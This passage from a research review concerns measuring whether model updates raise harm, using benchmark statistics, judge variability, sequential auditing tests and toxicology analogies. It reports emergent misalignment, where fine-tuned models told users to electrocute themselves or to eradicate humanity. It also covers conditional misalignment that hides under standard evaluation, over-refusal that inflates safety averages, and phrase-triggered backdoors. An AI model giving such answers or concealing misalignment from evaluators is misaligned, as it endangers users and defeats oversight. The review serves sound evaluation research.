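Here $\theta_m$ is the model's ability and $b_j$ is the item's difficulty, the ability at which a model has an even chance of passing. The discrimination, $a_j$, determines how sharply the chance of passing rises with ability. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated each model's ability on each benchmark and then looked for patterns across the 134 models with complete data.

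A single factor explained 47% of the differences between models, but it should have explained most of them if the benchmarks all measured one thing called safety. Three factors explained 77%, and the researchers named them refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both reward refusing harmful requests, had a correlation of 0.89. Both had correlations of around −0.7 with OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful. Truthfulness had almost no relation to strictness.

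Models that refuse more harmful requests tend to refuse more harmless ones too. Five of the eight benchmarks test refusal of harmful requests, and only OR-Bench-Hard is included to test excessive refusal. If a model began refusing an extra ten percentage points of all requests, five scores would rise by ten points and one would fall by ten. If the other two stayed the same, the average would rise by five points. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues warn that a model can improve its aggregate score in this way while becoming less useful, and recommend reporting the abilities separately.

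They also caution that their factor names summarise statistical patterns, and that the data do not clearly show whether there are two factors or three. The correlations are across different models, so they don't prove that every update has to trade one kind of refusal against the other, and a developer might improve both.

### Emergent misalignment

A result that Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 is much harder to classify. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with replies that contained security flaws. The model learned to write insecure code, as expected, but it also began giving disturbing answers to questions unrelated to programming. It told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for eradicating humanity, as Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) recount in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. Researchers call this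 emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), it did not appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code presented as educational, so flawed code alone was not enough to cause it.

Most later studies use the original measure. Researchers ask the model a few open-ended questions, often the same eight, and a judge scores each reply from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. They discard replies that score 50 or less for coherence and count any remaining reply as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment.

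The effect replicates, but its size varies widely. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports lower alignment scores after insecure-code training in all four model families it covers. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports more misalignment from incorrect advice on subjects such as health, law and personal finance than from insecure code, and slightly more from subtle errors than from obvious ones. But in *Activation Oracles* (2025), where ordinary conversations made up half of the training data, only one of six models showed a significant effect, at 18%, give or take 8 points. Domingues and colleagues trained eight open-weight models (which anyone can download and modify) on insecure code and found an average misalignment rate of 0.00 on the eight original questions. Differences in the models, the training settings or both may explain the gap.

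Unusual training of any kind may also produce some misaligned answers. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on unpopular aesthetic preferences, and 5.88% of its coherent replies counted as misaligned. Training on scatological answers gave 4.52%. Both rates are comparable to some in the literature, since the same set of replies could score from 3.7% to 12.9% depending on the judge and the treatment of borderline scores. This weakens the claim that insecure code has a special effect, but it does not make the replies safer, because advice to electrocute yourself is equally dangerous whatever training produced it.

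Whether an alarming answer is itself harmful depends on how close it is to causing an injury. In these experiments the answers went to researchers and automated judges, so the path stopped at a harmful output. A real user who received the advice about electrocution would be one action away from serious injury. A declaration that humanity should end gives the reader no comparable action to take. It could matter a great deal if the model acted accordingly while controlling a computer, but open-ended questions do not test that.

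There is better evidence that the answers are a warning. Domingues and colleagues tested eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, discrimination and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, with about 400 items for each. They combined eight models with 13 training sets and left out test items from the subject of the training, since a model trained on bad medical advice is expected to give more of it. They expressed each change as a share of the room left for worsening:

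$$\Delta = \frac{r_{\text{updated}} - r_{\text{baseline}}}{1 - r_{\text{baseline}}}$$

A model whose rate of deception rose from 60% to 80% would therefore have a shift of 0.5. Across the 104 combinations, the rate on the eight original questions had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the average shift. Control models trained on the same prompts with good answers showed almost no shift. So a model that gives alarming answers to artificial questions is likely to misbehave on more realistic ones too.

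The misalignment rate on the original questions poorly predicts which harm to expect. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. The rate explained only 28% of the variation in deception. Models fine-tuned on insecure code had an average rate of 0.00 but still shifted by 0.18 on discrimination. Help with weapons of mass destruction, arguably the most severe of the eight harms, shifted least, with no model averaging more than 0.176. An evaluator who had named that harm at the start would have learned little about it from the misalignment rate.

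A good result on the standard questions can also be misleading. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) covers three common remedies: mixing good data into the bad, training afterwards on helpful and harmless conversations, and inoculation prompting, which adds instructions during training that ask for the bad behaviour, so that the model does not adopt it generally. With any of the three, the model could look well behaved under standard evaluation but remain broadly misaligned when a prompt contained certain cues.

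Some bad answers are signs of neither harm nor malice. Ministral-3-14B had the largest average shift in the study by Domingues and colleagues, at 0.565, but it also lost 6.7 percentage points on tests of general capability, so part of its shift may reflect a damaged model giving worse answers. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) tells the judge to count an answer only if it actively includes something harmful, which excludes gibberish and unhelpful replies. That rule is sensible for studying a model's tendencies, but it misses some harms, since an unhelpful answer in an emergency can lead to injury.

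### Signs inside the model

Evaluators can also check a model for problems before it writes anything. As a language model processes a prompt, it computes many internal numbers called activations. Messenger (2026), in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis*, used them to detect tampering with safety training. The method takes 16 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts, such as how to build an explosive device at home and how to build a birdhouse at home, and measures how far apart the two groups' activations are, in standard deviations. Messenger scored 14 models this way, then gave each one 20 harmful requests and counted how often it complied.

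The correlation between the score and compliance was −0.546. Models that separated harmful from harmless prompts more clearly tended to comply less, but the score accounted for only about 30% of the variation in compliance. The rank correlation was −0.423, which was not statistically significant with so few models.

The score was better at detecting a lack of safety training. The two models that had never had such training and two trained on data without refusals all scored below 1.5, against a pass mark of 3.5. Even so, Messenger's thresholds correctly classified only 10 of the 14 models when tested on models left out of the calibration. Two altered models passed with scores of 4.54 and 5.45, though they complied with 100% and 97% of the harmful requests, respectively. Comparing each with its unaltered original gave some sign of tampering in the first but none in the second.

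In Messenger's figures, the correlation between score and compliance is about 0.04 among the six safety-trained models that passed. Two of them scored 4.66 and 4.55, yet one complied with 5% of the requests and the other with 57%. Most of the overall correlation seems to come from the gap between models with and without safety training. The score would therefore be little help in deciding whether an ordinary update had made a safety-trained model more dangerous.

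The score alone cannot show whether a change is adverse, just as a liver enzyme measurement alone cannot. The score is only weakly linked to compliance, and several more events would have to follow compliance before an injury occurred.

### Whether to count early signs as harm

One reason to treat early signs as adverse is that an evaluator who insists on seeing injuries will get the evidence only after people are hurt. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that calls for more evidence delayed action on tobacco, ozone-depleting chemicals and fossil fuels long after the harms were apparent. They add that AI risks of this kind are unprecedented and hard to measure, so strict standards of proof could create blind spots where the danger is greatest.

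A simple calculation supports this. Let $q$ be the probability that a sign leads to the harm, $H$ the cost of the harm and $D$ the cost of holding back the update. If holding it back would prevent the harm, it is worth doing when

$$qH > D$$

If the harm would be 10,000 times as costly as the delay, a probability above one in 10,000 is enough.

A large enough $H$ can justify a reaction to almost any sign, and nobody has measured $q$ for most signs. An evaluator needs some reason to think that the sign makes the harm more likely, such as evidence for the next event on the path. Without it, developers may withhold useful updates unnecessarily, or improve the sign without reducing the harm, for example by raising a safety average through indiscriminate refusal. Gupta and colleagues add that exaggerated findings use up limited safety resources and damage the field's credibility.

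They propose matching the response to the evidence. Behavioural evidence is enough to justify monitoring, further investigation and public disclosure. Functional evidence makes a stronger case for restricting a model's use. They allow that the right standard also depends on how bad a missed harm would be compared with a false alarm. They object mainly to describing uncertain evidence as settled.

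This works well for harms such as bad medical advice, where researchers can study how people respond without putting them in danger. It works less well for weapons, because nobody can ethically hand out working instructions for a nerve agent to see how many people use them. Functional evidence for such harms will be indirect at best. Evaluators who wait for direct evidence would in practice never act, and they have good reason to count the output itself as adverse when the harm is this severe.

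## Establishing that behaviour has changed

After naming the harm and choosing an endpoint, evaluators have to find out whether the updated model really does worse on that endpoint than the baseline. To do that, they need to know the background variability, which they can measure by comparing the baseline model with itself.

### Comparing a model with itself

In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) ran a null test on 40 configurations of two small open models. One set of questions tested whether a model would turn down resources or access that its task did not require. Each configuration answered every question twice, so the true difference between its two scores was zero. The scores still typically differed by about 3 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval excluded zero in 2 of the 40 comparisons, as expected by chance, since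 about one such interval in twenty misses the true value. If ten had excluded zero, the intervals would have been too narrow, and some of the changes Kaplan later found with them would probably have been noise.

Asking a model the same questions twice reveals only part of the background variability in its scores. A score also depends on which prompts the evaluators picked, how they worded them, who or what judged the replies, and what settings the model ran with.

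| Source of variability | What evaluators hold fixed | What they vary |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice of words | Model, prompts, judge and settings | They ask for a second reply to each prompt |
| Choice of prompts | Model, judge and settings | They draw a second set of similar prompts, or estimate the effect from how much scores differ between prompts |
| Wording of prompts | The meaning of each request | They paraphrase it |
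| Judge | The replies | They score the same replies again, with the same instructions and with reworded ones |
| Settings and servers | The model's weights | They run the model on another machine or with another setting |

Noise from the choice of prompts is easy to overlook because rerunning the same prompts doesn't reveal it. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, imagines two models that never vary their answers, so each gets the same score on every rerun. On 100 true-or-false questions, one gets 50 right and the other 52. With a different 100 questions, either score could easily move by five, so the gap of two is weak evidence that one model is better.

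For one model, the variance of the average score over $n$ prompts is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\operatorname{Var}(x) + \frac{\overline{\sigma^2}}{K}\right)$$

Here $x$ is the model's long-run average score on a prompt, which differs from prompt to prompt. $\overline{\sigma^2}$ is the average variance among its replies to the same prompt, and $K$ is the number of replies per prompt. Extra replies reduce only the second term, while extra prompts reduce both.

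Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature to remove randomness. Temperature controls how often a model picks a less likely word. Suppose a model answers one prompt harmfully 40% of the time and another 60% of the time. At zero temperature it always picks the likeliest word, so it may look safe on the first prompt and always harmful on the second. The replies to each prompt no longer vary, but the results differ more between prompts. In one of Miller's examples this triples the variance between questions, and in another it also shifts the average score. A safety test at zero temperature may also miss a harmful reply that real users would sometimes get.

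The server a model runs on can also affect its scores. Kaplan ran one unmodified model on several rented servers, and its scores varied by up to about 3 points. An evaluator who tests the baseline model on Monday and the updated model on Friday may therefore mistake a change in the servers for a change in the model. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (Krishnamachari, 2026) recommends running both systems under the same conditions, in shuffled order, which reduces this risk.

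Some settings can hide a change in behaviour. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, a model that can reason step by step before it answers, on medical advice. With reasoning on, which is the default, the model's answers showed no detectable shift towards self-interest, even when three-quarters of the advice was subtly harmful. With reasoning off, the same model became steadily worse as the share of harmful advice grew. Anyone who tested only the default would have reported no change, so evaluators need to test both settings if customers can turn reasoning off.

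### Pairing the prompts

Evaluators can remove much of the noise by giving both models the same prompts and comparing the two replies to each one. Let $d_i$ be the updated model's behaviour score on prompt $i$ minus the baseline model's, and let $\bar d$ be the average over all $n$ prompts. The standard error of $\bar d$ is then

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(d_i-\bar d)^2}$$

In an invented example, both models answer the same 1,000 prompts, and the judge scores each reply 1 if it is harmful and 0 if it is safe. On 30 prompts the baseline's reply was safe and the updated model's is harmful. On 10 prompts the reverse happened, and on the other 960 the two scores are the same. The rate of harmful replies has risen by (30 − 10)/1,000, or 2.0 percentage points. The standard error is

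$$SE \approx \sqrt{\frac{0.040-0.020^2}{1{,}000}} \approx 0.0063$$

The standard error is 0.63 points, so the 95% confidence interval is 2.0 ± 1.96 × 0.63, or about 0.8 to 3.2 points. The interval excludes zero, so the rise is probably real, but whether the update is acceptable depends on the margin.

The evidence is the imbalance between 30 and 10. If nothing had changed, each of those 40 prompts would have been as likely to move one way as the other, and 40 tosses of a fair coin split at least that unevenly only about twice in a thousand tries. If 20 prompts had turned harmful and 20 safe, just as many replies would have changed, but there would be no sign of a change in the overall rate. Even so, if only five prompts move each way when the baseline model is compared with itself, a split of 20 and 20 suggests that the update has changed which requests the model fails on, and so perhaps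 which users are at risk.

Suppose the baseline model gave 50 harmful replies and the updated model 70. Without pairing, if each model had answered its own sample of 1,000 prompts, the standard error would be 1.06 points and the interval would run from −0.1 to 4.1, which is consistent with no change.

Pairing works best with several replies per prompt. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, once both models answer the same questions, the randomness of their replies usually adds more noise than the choice of questions does. On HumanEval, a test with 164 programming problems, two typical models must differ by about 11 points without pairing for the difference to be statistically significant. Pairing alone lowers this threshold to about 8 points, and pairing combined with averaging over many replies lowers it to 2 to 4.

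### What a test can miss

A test that finds no significant change should come with its detection limit. By convention, this is the smallest true change that the test would find 80% of the time:

$$\text{detection limit} \approx (1.96 + 0.84)\times SE = 2.8 \times SE$$

If the true change were 1.96 standard errors, the threshold for significance, half of all results would fall below it by chance. Increasing the true change by 0.84 standard errors reduces that share to 20%.

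In the example with 1,000 prompts, the detection limit is 2.8 × 0.63, or about 1.8 points. The test would detect a true rise of one point only about 35% of the time. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts, so halving the limit takes four times as many prompts. Detecting a one-point rise 80% of the time would take about 3,100. Miller calculates that, under assumptions he considers reasonable, a paired test needs roughly 1,000 questions to detect a three-point difference.

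Many safety tests are much smaller than that. Kaplan used 35 harmful requests from HarmBench, and the detection limits ranged from 11 to 23 percentage points, depending on the models. After fine-tuning on correct medical advice, Qwen refused 79% of these requests, down from 87%. An 8-point drop could matter a great deal to the public, but the test was too small to distinguish it from noise.

Counting prompts can overstate how much independent evidence an evaluation has. Krishnamachari describes students who simulate a million data packets in a single run, then calculate as if they had a million independent observations, when they have one run. AI evaluators make the same mistake if they write 50 requests, paraphrase each 20 times and report a sample of 1,000. Replies to paraphrases of the same request tend to be right or wrong together, so the effective sample may be much closer to 50. On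 DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that the standard error tripled, from 0.44 to 1.34, once he treated questions on the same passage as related. *evalci* includes this correction and a calculation of how many items a test needs.

### When the judge changes the result

A judge model can be very consistent and still have a large effect on the result. When Kaplan had a judge model score the same 600 replies twice with the same instructions, the model gave 98.5% of them the same label both times. But repeating the scoring reveals only random errors, because a judge whose instructions make it too strict will be too strict both times.

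In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) collected six models' replies to the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench and had one judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, score every reply under 12 versions of its instructions. All 12 used the same definition of harm, but DeepSeek V3's measured rate of harmful replies ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%.

Whether a version told the judge to check a reply claim by claim or assess it as a whole made only a modest difference. The choice of words mattered more. Two versions both asked for a claim-by-claim check and cast the judge as an expert, one as an "expert in AI safety assessment" and the other as a "seasoned content safety specialist". The rest of their wording also differed slightly. The first gave DeepSeek V3 a rate of 13.3% and the second 33.3%.

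Most of this instability came from requests to reproduce copyrighted text, where people can reasonably disagree about what is harmful. The rate for those requests varied by 39.6 points across the 12 versions. It varied by 4.3 points for chemical and biological requests, and not at all for harassment, where the judge never found a harmful reply. Copyright makes up a quarter of HarmBench, so a swing of nearly 40 points in that category moves the overall rate by about 10. An evaluator who has named a specific harm and left copyright out should therefore see a much smaller effect. Zhang had no human labels for comparison, so could not determine which version was the most accurate.

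Using identical instructions for both models removes some of the problem, but the judge may still be stricter with one model than the other. The change of wording that added 20 points to DeepSeek V3's rate added only 2 to GPT-4.1's. Under one wording, GLM-5 had a higher rate of harmful replies than Claude Sonnet 4.6 (7.9% against 5.8%), but under another it had a lower one (15.0% against 16.8%). Two versions of one model are probably more alike than GLM-5 and Claude are, so the judge's errors should cancel out better between them. Evaluators should still score both sets of replies under several wordings to see whether the direction of the change holds.

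Judges may also respond too little to changes that should matter. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (Reynolds, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers gave judges altered definitions of safety. Applying the new definitions faithfully would have changed more than 15% of the verdicts, but the judges changed about 5%. An evaluator who writes a new definition of harm into the instructions can't assume that the judge will follow it.

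Developers also update the models that serve as judges. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, compared old and new versions of three judges on a fixed set of machine learning research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about 0.3 standard deviations, contrary to the common assumption that newer judges are stricter. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on a small set of specially chosen proposals, but on the wider set the difference could have been due to chance.

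The third judge, Mistral-Small 3.2, gave 93% of the proposals the same score. It wrote comments specific to each proposal and listed more defects in the flawed ones, but its final scores hardly distinguished the flawed proposals from the others. A safety evaluation that used a judge with this fault would rate almost any two models as equally harmful, so it would report no change however bad the update was.

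Zhang and Yang recommend a different response to each kind of failure. If the new judge's scores have all moved up or down together, evaluators can convert between the old scale and the new one. If the new judge ranks items differently, no conversion will work, and they have to rescore everything. If it has stopped distinguishing between items, they should not use it. To find out which failure has occurred, Zhang and Yang suggest making about 200 calls on a reference set. The set should resemble the real task, because the Mistral version that stopped distinguishing between items on another task could still tell pieces of computer code apart.

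These results come from rating research proposals, and the sizes of the shifts may be quite different for harmful replies. But the same problem would affect any comparison of the baseline model's old scores with an updated model's scores from a newer judge. Evaluators can avoid it by keeping the baseline's replies and having one judge score both sets.

### Testing while replies arrive

Ordinary significance tests assume that evaluators fix the number of prompts in advance. A regulator who monitors a model month after month can't easily do that, and repeatedly testing the accumulating data makes false alarms more likely. If the regulator tests all the data so far at the 5% level after each of ten equal batches, stopping at the first significant result, the chance of a false alarm is about 19% when nothing has changed.

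Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, offer a test that evaluators can check as often as they like. It treats evidence as the winnings of an imaginary bettor, who starts with a wealth of 1 and bets on each prompt that the two models' behaviour scores follow different patterns. In the strict form of the test, where any change counts, the wealth after prompt $t$ is

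$$W_t = W_{t-1}\times\bigl(1+\phi(b_t)-\phi(b'_t)\bigr), \qquad W_0=1$$

Here $b_t$ is the baseline model's behaviour score on the prompt and $b'_t$ is the updated model's. The function $\phi$ is a small neural network that turns each score into a number between −0.5 and 0.5. It learns which scores one model gets more often than the other. Evaluators train it only on earlier prompts, so each bet is on replies that were not in its training data.

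If the models behave alike, $\phi$ has the same average for both, so each bet leaves the wealth unchanged on average, whatever the strategy. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the wealth ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is then at most $\alpha$. To keep the false-alarm rate to 5%, evaluators stop and declare a change when the wealth reaches 20. They can check after every batch because the bound holds for the whole test, however long it runs.

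In the example where 30 of 1,000 prompts turn from safe to harmful and 10 turn from harmful to safe, suppose the network has learned to output 0.2 for a safe reply and −0.2 for a harmful one. Each prompt that turns harmful multiplies the wealth by 1.4, each that turns safe multiplies it by 0.6, and the rest don't change it. After all 1,000 prompts the wealth is 1.4³⁰ × 0.6¹⁰, or about 146, well above the alarm threshold of 20. At that pace it would typically reach 20 after about 600 prompts. If 20 prompts had changed in each direction, the wealth would have ended at about 0.03. A real test would be somewhat slower, because the network first has to learn what to bet on.

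Richter and colleagues tried the strict test on three open models. They fine-tuned each on unsafe answers, saved ten altered versions during training, and used an automated toxicity score to compare these with the original. With up to 2,000 prompts per test, they detected even the least altered versions of Llama 3 nearly 80% of the time. The more heavily altered versions took fewer prompts, often only a few hundred. When they compared each original model with itself, using different random seeds, the false alarm rate stayed below 5%.

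Richter and colleagues also repeated a standard test after every batch, for comparison. It raised false alarms in 8.3% of runs for two of the three models, while their own betting test did so in at most 4.2%. With 24 runs per model, that is two false alarms against one or none, so the experiment adds little evidence for the betting test, and its main support is the theorem. Random errors by the judge don't undermine the betting test. When Richter and colleagues added noise to the toxicity scores, it needed more prompts but eventually detected the altered models just as often.

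The test can miss rare, isolated changes. For example, someone might plant a backdoor that makes a model behave dangerously only when a prompt contains a certain phrase. If one prompt in 100,000 contains the phrase, a test with 4,000 prompts has a 4% chance of including it. The test is guaranteed to find any difference in the scores eventually, but that could take millions of prompts. It can't detect a change that the judge doesn't score, such as worse medical advice in a test of toxicity.

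The strict form of the test also ignores the direction of change. It would flag a model for becoming less toxic as well as more toxic, because the bettor can profit from any difference. Richter and colleagues describe another version that tolerates small changes, but someone has to decide how small.

### Models that change without notice

Many customers use a model through an API, which lets their software send prompts to a company's servers. The company can change the model without telling them. Chauvin and colleagues ran their one-letter test every hour for more than four months on 189 API services from 10 providers, and found 37 suspected changes across 29 services. All but three of these suspected changes affected open-weight models, which customers might expect to stay the same because the published weights do. Two providers said they could not share details, and one of them, Nebius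 AI, added that it makes changes regularly.

The one-letter test needs the model's token probabilities, which not every company reveals. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) presents a method that needs only the text of the reply. It finds prompts on which the model is almost equally likely to give either of two answers, so that a tiny change to the model can noticeably alter how often it gives each one, and then watches for such shifts. The method costs about a thirtieth as much as comparable ones and has been demonstrated on 131 services.

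Behaviour that matters for safety can also change while a model's name stays the same. Kaplan cites a study by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart. In long conversations, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour had reversed.

Two versions of a model hardly ever have exactly the same rate of any behaviour, so evaluators can detect a difference between almost any pair if they can afford to run enough prompts. If 4% of prompts change score between versions, as in the example of 30 and 10, the detection limit is about 1.8 percentage points with 1,000 prompts, 0.18 with 100,000 and 0.06 with a million. If evaluators called every detected change harmful, their verdict on an update would depend on their budget. One company could reject an update after running a million prompts while another passed the same update after running a thousand, though the risk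 to users would be the same.

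## Setting the size of change that counts as harmful

Evaluators can set a margin, the largest worsening they will tolerate, so that their budget doesn't determine whether a change counts as harmful. But some margins are themselves based on the test's precision. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, Brom (2026) compared AI models that choose among listed options and treated an accuracy loss of less than 2 percentage points as unimportant. Brom acknowledges that this margin reflects the test's precision, not the harm from errors, since 2,000 test items can't reliably show a smaller difference. With 8,000 items, the same reasoning would give a margin of about 1 point, although each wrong answer would harm users just as much. Brom advises people to use a smaller margin if a wrong action would be very harmful to them.

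### Ordinary variation and known models

Another common approach is to base the threshold on background variability. If a model's rate of harmful replies already differs by 0.5 percentage points between servers, and nobody minds, a rise of 0.3 points seems hard to object to. Evaluators can easily measure this variation for almost any endpoint without knowing the consequences.

The normal variation in a test's results has no fixed relation to how much harm a change does. If the margin is based on that variation, a noisier test gives a looser margin, so a developer with a poor test has more room to make the model worse. Fluctuations also average out, unlike a lasting change. A rate that swings half a percentage point either side of 2% still averages 2%, but a permanent rise of half a point brings the average to 2.5%.

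Toxicologists sometimes scale their thresholds in a similar way. *Benchmark Response Values for Error‐Corrected Sequencing Mutagenicity Assessment Technologies* describes a rule that sets the critical effect at one-eighth of the largest effect the endpoint can show, on a logarithmic scale. If a chemical can multiply mutations by at most 20, the critical effect is a rise of about 45%, because 20 to the power of one-eighth is 1.45. When the maximum is unknown, toxicologists can use the spread among animals in the same group. According to the paper, nobody can yet judge objectively whether such small effects are adverse.

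Evaluators can also compare the update with a model whose record they know. If millions of people used an earlier version without serious trouble, a new version that behaves almost identically is probably acceptable too. Evaluators can also use a model known to be bad as an example of unacceptable behavior. This approach works even for harms that nobody can count, but a clean record may only mean that nobody looked for harm. An update can also be much better than a model known to be bad and still be unacceptable.

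Richter and colleagues tried both approaches in the tolerant version of their betting test. Their tolerance is a distance between the two models' patterns of behaviour scores:

$$\mathcal{D} = \sup_{\phi}\, \mathbb{E}\bigl[\phi(b)-\phi(b')\bigr]$$

As before, $b$ and $b'$ are the two models' scores on a prompt, and $\phi$ is any betting function that the test allows. The distance is the largest average gain per prompt that a bettor could make from the difference between the models. If the judge gave only yes-or-no scores, the distance would be at most the gap between the two rates of harmful replies. A distance of 0.0038 would then mean a gap of at least 0.38 percentage points, and 0.076 a gap of at least 7.6 points. Richter and colleagues used continuous scores, so these conversions are only a rough guide.

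| Tolerance | Source of the tolerance | Models compared | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0038 | Toxicity of Llama 3 8B under default and altered sampling settings | The original and five versions fine-tuned on unrelated tasks | Change detected in all five, in every run |
| Raised in steps to 0.076 | Toxicity of Llama 3 8B and of a version trained to refuse less | The same | Detection fell as the tolerance neared each version's own distance from the original |
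| 0.0072 | Translations by Llama 3 8B with and without examples in the prompt | Llama 3 8B and Aya 23 8B, a multilingual model | Difference detected in nearly every run after 100 prompts |
| 0.0604 | The same, for Llama 3 70B | Llama 3 70B and Aya 23 35B | No difference detected in up to 600 prompts |

An auditor could therefore pass or fail the same fine-tuned model by choosing a different tolerance. The lowest tolerance depends on how far Richter and colleagues changed the sampling settings. They raised the temperature from 0.7 to 1.2, among other changes, looking for settings that were realistic but different enough to have some effect. A smaller change would probably have given a stricter tolerance.

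The model trained to refuse less was a poor choice of extreme, because one of the five ordinary versions was more toxic and further from the original than it was. That version was fine-tuned on describing code, detecting stereotypes and altering sentences.

The translation results show another weakness of this rule, which tolerates larger changes in models that depend more on their prompts. Aya 23 8B scored an average of 0.297 on a measure of similarity to reference translations, against 0.168 for Llama 3 8B, so the test flagged an improvement. Llama 3 70B was more sensitive to examples in the prompt, which raised its score from 0.079 to 0.121. The rule therefore gave it a tolerance eight times as large, and the test did not flag Aya 23 35B, which scored 0.123.

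Richter and colleagues found that estimates of the distance could keep rising as they used more data, up to the limit of their dataset, so the tolerance may depend on how much data the auditor uses to estimate it. They present their tolerance values as possible strategies and say that the right one depends on the use. None of the values came from an estimate of damage, such as how many people a more toxic model would hurt.

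### Changes that people notice

In medicine, the minimal important difference is the smallest change in a score that patients themselves consider important. To find it, researchers often have patients fill in a questionnaire at two visits and ask at the second whether they feel better, worse or about the same. Suppose patients rate their pain from 0 to 100. Scores rise by an average of 2 points among those who feel about the same and 12 points among those who feel a little worse. The researchers might then take 12 points as the smallest worsening that matters.

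AI evaluators could have people work with each version of a model for a week, without telling them which is which, and ask whether one was worse. By repeating this with several pairs of versions, they could estimate how far a test score has to fall before users care. A major advantage of this method is that the people affected decide what matters. Anthropic might have learned from such a study that users would reject the lower reasoning level in its coding tool.

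Surveying users fails when people can't notice the harm or trace it to the model. A job applicant won't know that ranking software placed them slightly lower, and someone with chest pain may be grateful for a model's false reassurance. The victim of a scam email that a model helped write isn't a user, so the survey would miss that harm.

An average can also hide serious harm to some patients. If the smallest worsening that matters is 12 points, a treatment that raises average pain by only 3 points may still have raised it by 12 in a quarter of the patients and left the rest unchanged.

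### The benchmark dose

Unlike the older no-observed-adverse-effect level, a benchmark dose starts from the size of the response. Toxicologists first decide how large a response matters and then estimate the dose that produces it. More, Bampidis and colleagues (2022), in *Guidance on the use of the benchmark dose approach in risk assessment*, set out the European Food Safety Authority's current method. For an injury that an animal either has or lacks, they define the benchmark response as an extra risk:

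$$\text{BMR} = \frac{\pi(\text{BMD})-\pi(0)}{1-\pi(0)}$$

Here $\pi(0)$ is the share of untreated animals with the injury, and $\pi(\text{BMD})$ is the share at the benchmark dose. In a hypothetical example, 10% of untreated rats have a liver injury and assessors choose a benchmark response of 10%. Ten percent of the 90% without the injury is 9%, so they look for the dose at which 10% + 9% = 19% of rats would have the injury.

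The assessors fit several curves to the results from all the dose groups and average them, giving more weight to the curves that fit better. Suppose the averaged curve reaches 19% at 40 milligrams per kilogram, with a 90% credible interval from 25 to 60. They normally take the lower end, 25, as the starting point for setting a safe human intake. At that dose, the extra risk is unlikely to exceed 10%.

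European assessors prefer the benchmark dose mainly because they know how large an effect they are allowing. At a no-observed-adverse-effect level, the true effect is unknown, and More and colleagues report that an undetected extra risk can exceed 10%. The benchmark dose also tends to give a stricter limit when data are poor, because with fewer rats the interval widens and its lower end usually falls. The no-observed-adverse-effect level tends to do the opposite, which discourages companies from running larger studies, according to the Committee on Toxicity's *Benchmark Dose Modelling in a UK Chemical Risk Assessment Framework*. The benchmark dose can also fall between tested doses. On average the two methods give similar limits, so the benefit lies in knowing the effect size and its uncertainty.

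Someone still has to choose the benchmark response, and detection limits have influenced that choice. More and colleagues trace the usual 10% partly to an earlier conclusion that this was the smallest increase most studies could detect. For measurements on a continuous scale, such as organ weight, Hardy and colleagues had recommended defaulting to a 5% change in the average when experts could not agree. Under the stricter 2022 guidance, assessors should not use an endpoint to set a safe intake if nobody can argue that a particular size of change in it is biologically relevant.

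An AI version of the benchmark dose would need a harm that researchers can measure in people, an agreed increase in that harm, and records of exposure at several levels, including none. For example, researchers might ask how many hours a week with a companion chatbot raise the risk of severe loneliness by 5%. They would also need some assurance that the chatbot caused the loneliness, since lonely people may use it more.

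Research on pesticides suggests that exposure would be the hardest part to measure. In *Scientific Opinion of the PPR Panel on the follow‐up of the findings*, Ockleford, Adriaanse and colleagues (2017) identified poor measurement of exposure as the main limitation of studies linking pesticides to human illness. Many studies recorded only generic groups of pesticides, although the EU had approved around 480 active substances. A survey that asks people whether they "use AI" would have the same fault. Even asking which model they use may not be specific enough, because companies can change a model without changing its name.

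A benchmark dose for training would be easier to estimate, because developers can vary the share of harmful examples themselves, as Kaplan did with medical advice. A developer could decide how large a rise in harmful replies matters, then estimate the share of harmful examples that produces it. This estimate would help the developer decide how carefully to screen the data, but the developer would still need to justify the size of the rise.

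### Expert judgement

Experts can consider things that are hard to put into a formula, such as whether an injury is reversible and whether it affects children. More and colleagues allow assessors to use structured interviews with experts when no benchmark response is established. In EFSA's *Re‐evaluation of the risks to public health* from bisphenol A, a chemical used in some food packaging, experts made initial assessments and then discussed them in facilitated meetings, with charts of the estimated effect sizes. Collecting these assessments before the discussion makes it harder for one confident speaker to sway the group.

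The main weakness of relying on expert judgement is that experts can agree and still be wrong, especially about a harm so new that nobody has been able to check earlier judgements against results. They may also all stand to gain from the same answer. If a developer's own staff set the margin, their agreement is weak evidence that it is right, so they need to give written reasons that outsiders can dispute.

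### Expected damage

Evaluators can also work backwards from the number of injuries that society is prepared to tolerate. Let $N$ be the number of relevant conversations a year, $h$ the average number of injuries per harmful reply, and $T$ the number of extra injuries tolerated each year. If an update raises the rate of harmful replies by $\delta$, it causes $N\delta h$ extra injuries. Setting this equal to $T$ gives the margin:

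$$\delta = \frac{T}{N h}$$

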